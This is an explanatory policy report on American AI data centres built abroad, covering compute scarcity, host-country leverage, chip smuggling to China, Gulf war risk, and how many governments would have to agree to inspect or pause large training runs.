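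The effect of building abroad on American companies' computing capacity depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. A data centre in Johor adds to the compute an American company can use if the company has chips but lacks the electricity to run them, but it competes with the company's own data centres if those are empty for lack of chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that his company's biggest problem was power, not a glut of compute, which favours building abroad. But Blackwell chips are also scarce, and when a buyer such as G42 uses them for its own customers, American companies lose them altogether.

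Host countries gain bargaining power. A government can tax a data centre and require its operator to work with local partners and keep data in the country. It can also press a company that has invested billions of dollars there more easily than one that serves customers from another continent. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia as becoming an "AI landlord", which supplies the building and power while tenants bring the chips, models and customers. Gulf leaders had hoped for a stronger position, as the third centre of AI after the United States and China.

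The UAE has already won large concessions, but its compute had little to do with them. It received its favoured export status in July, before any of Stargate UAE was running. It already had influence through its money, its military help against Iran and perhaps its business ties to the Trump family. A finished campus would add to that influence.

The best-supported objection to building data centres abroad is that they give China access to computing. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. NVIDIA lets its cloud partners do up to 49 per cent of their business with Chinese customers. Some chips probably reached China itself. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only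 $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade statistics can also disagree for legitimate reasons.

The objection applies more to the old rules than to foreign sites. Until November, the US government had put few limits on renting computing capacity, and a Chinese company can still rent it more freely in Virginia than in Johor. A Malaysian site run by an American company with no Chinese tenants gives China very little, provided that somebody checks that these conditions hold.

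### What war does to the price

Iran's strikes have made it possible to measure the harm from Gulf sites' exposure to attack. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give three values for an Emirati site relative to an American one.

| Scenario | Construction delay | Extra cost of construction other than computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value against a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
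| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The assumed delay may be too long, since Khazna's date for the first 200 megawatts has slipped by only about three months so far. The assumed insurance cost may be far too low. The same paper cites an estimate that the price of war-risk cover in the Gulf had risen nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, insuring a $3.8 billion, 100-megawatt site for its full value would cost $190 million a year, ten times the short-war assumption. Owners may insure only part of the value, though, and premiums may fall if the fighting stops.

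The UAE's reliance on foreign-trained staff is another weakness, because people who moved to Abu Dhabi for work can leave. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists trained there, compared with more than 50 per cent in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States.

The risk of attack is an argument against building data centres in the Gulf, but not in Finland or Canada. Companies can respond to it by building elsewhere abroad.

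### What the host states want

Fear of being cut off from computing capacity is one of the strongest reasons host governments want data centres. Core42's Talal Al Kaissi told Khaleej Times' *'Build it and they will come'* (2026) that a country without its own capacity must "rent compute and become dependent on someone else", or rent the intelligence of other people's models. Malaysia wants its government cloud to protect classified information and personal data from exposure to foreign laws. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raise the concern that a foreign provider could throttle the computing available to a country's armed forces in a crisis.

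A local data centre addresses only some of a host country's fears about relying on foreign computing. It keeps data in the country and puts the machines under the jurisdiction of local courts. But an American operator still has to obey US government orders, and a site that runs on NVIDIA chips needs US approval for its next generation of equipment. The host has exchanged a dependence that could hurt it overnight for one that would take a few years to do so, which is worthwhile for a defence ministry.

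The UAE also wants something to sell after oil. Al Kaissi describes the Abu Dhabi campus as a factory for tokens that would meet domestic demand and export the rest. He says it could serve 3.9 billion people within 3,200 kilometres. Core42 wants to run sites in other countries under "digital embassies", agreements between governments that keep a customer's data under the law of the customer's country, wherever the machines are.

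Malaysia's interest is closer to ordinary industrial policy. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. France wants customers for its nuclear power and suppliers for its industry. Campus AI's president, Thibaud Desfossés, said every gigawatt should "compound value in France, not simply flow through it".

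Gulf rulers may also have hoped that American data centres would bring American protection, but Amazon's buildings did not deter Iran. Just Security points out that the rulers have instead had to deal with the consequences of a US-led war.

### China's position

The Chinese government rejects Washington's claim to decide who may use advanced chips, as its Foreign Ministry made clear when it attacked the November rule. Xu, a company chairman rather than an official, has given the fullest recent account of the strategy behind that position. He said that China could not accept others deciding whether to sell it chips, and that full self-sufficiency was the way forward for the government, Chinese industry and Huawei (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*). China has good reason to want self-sufficiency, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed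 to disruption in chip supplies as the United States.

Beijing also backs a campaign, led by Huawei, to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. For now the two aims conflict, because every Ascend chip sent to Malaysia is unavailable to Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia. A few showcase projects abroad would use few chips and could prepare the market for the 2030s, when Huawei hopes to have more to sell.

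China has proposed international bodies of its own, including a World AI Cooperation Organization. These would let countries without frontier laboratories take part in discussions of AI, which is attractive to states that resent American licences. They would also give China a say over rules that Washington now writes alone.

### How many governments would have to agree

Suppose governments wanted to inspect, limit or pause training runs at least as large as Grok 4's. A run of that size would take 100 days on about 195,000 H100-equivalents at 30 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI's estimates and projections for 2026 put Colossus 2 and New Carlisle in the United States, DayOne's site in Malaysia and the first phase of Stargate UAE above that capacity. Alibaba's largest listed site in China is smaller but could still complete the run in about 150 days.

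At least four governments would therefore have to let inspectors in: the United States, China, Malaysia and the UAE. If the announced gigawatt projects go ahead, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and France would join them, making ten. Developers can also link smaller sites, which would add more governments.

A threshold that rose as the largest training runs grew would keep the list shorter. A training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would need nearly 2 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. None of the sites on Epoch AI's list has that many yet, though Epoch projects that Stargate UAE will have 2 million by January 2028.

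The number also depends on what the governments want to do.

| Aim | Whose agreement is essential | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the machines | Every state that hosts a large site | A host can refuse entry |
| Slow the growth of capacity | The United States and Taiwan for most chips; China for its own | Chips already installed keep working |
| Pause training by American companies | The United States, wherever the chips are | It does not cover foreign companies |
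| Pause all large training runs | The United States, China, and any host whose own companies have enough chips | One refusal gives the others a reason to resume |

Building data centres abroad weakens Washington's control over computing less than their locations suggest, because five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute and Washington could in principle order them to stop a job in any country. It could not give that order to a foreign owner. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and Core42 runs its own models on them, pausing that work would require Abu Dhabi's consent. If G42 became an American company, Washington could in principle order the pause itself.

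Even friendly governments cooperated poorly in the Megaspeed case. Singapore said it had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials during its 2025 investigation. Malaysia said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. Malaysian rules don't oblige data centres to name their users, and the trade minister said that if Megaspeed's local affiliate had bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see what law would let him investigate (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Malaysia is now considering a law to monitor data centres. Enforcing a limit on training would be harder than finding missing chips, because inspectors would have to learn what the machines were computing.

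Spreading computing capacity across more countries arguably helps oversight. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think host countries will have a substantial say over safety tests and permitted uses. If all the large clusters were in the United States and China, an agreement would need only two signatures, but other countries could do little if the two governments refused to sign or chose to race. Hosts such as Malaysia or France could insist on inspections that Washington would not ask for.

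But hosts also compete for investment. A government that enforced a pause would lose about $2 billion of computing a month for every gigawatt it closed, while less scrupulous neighbours carried on. Inspection rights are easiest to win before the chips arrive. Discussing the AI Diffusion Rule on the January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip-policy specialist Jimmy Goodrich similarly said that without a record of where all the large data centres and chips were, checking them was like looking for a needle in a haystack. The July 2026 UAE rule let G42 import its chips without requiring inspection rights.
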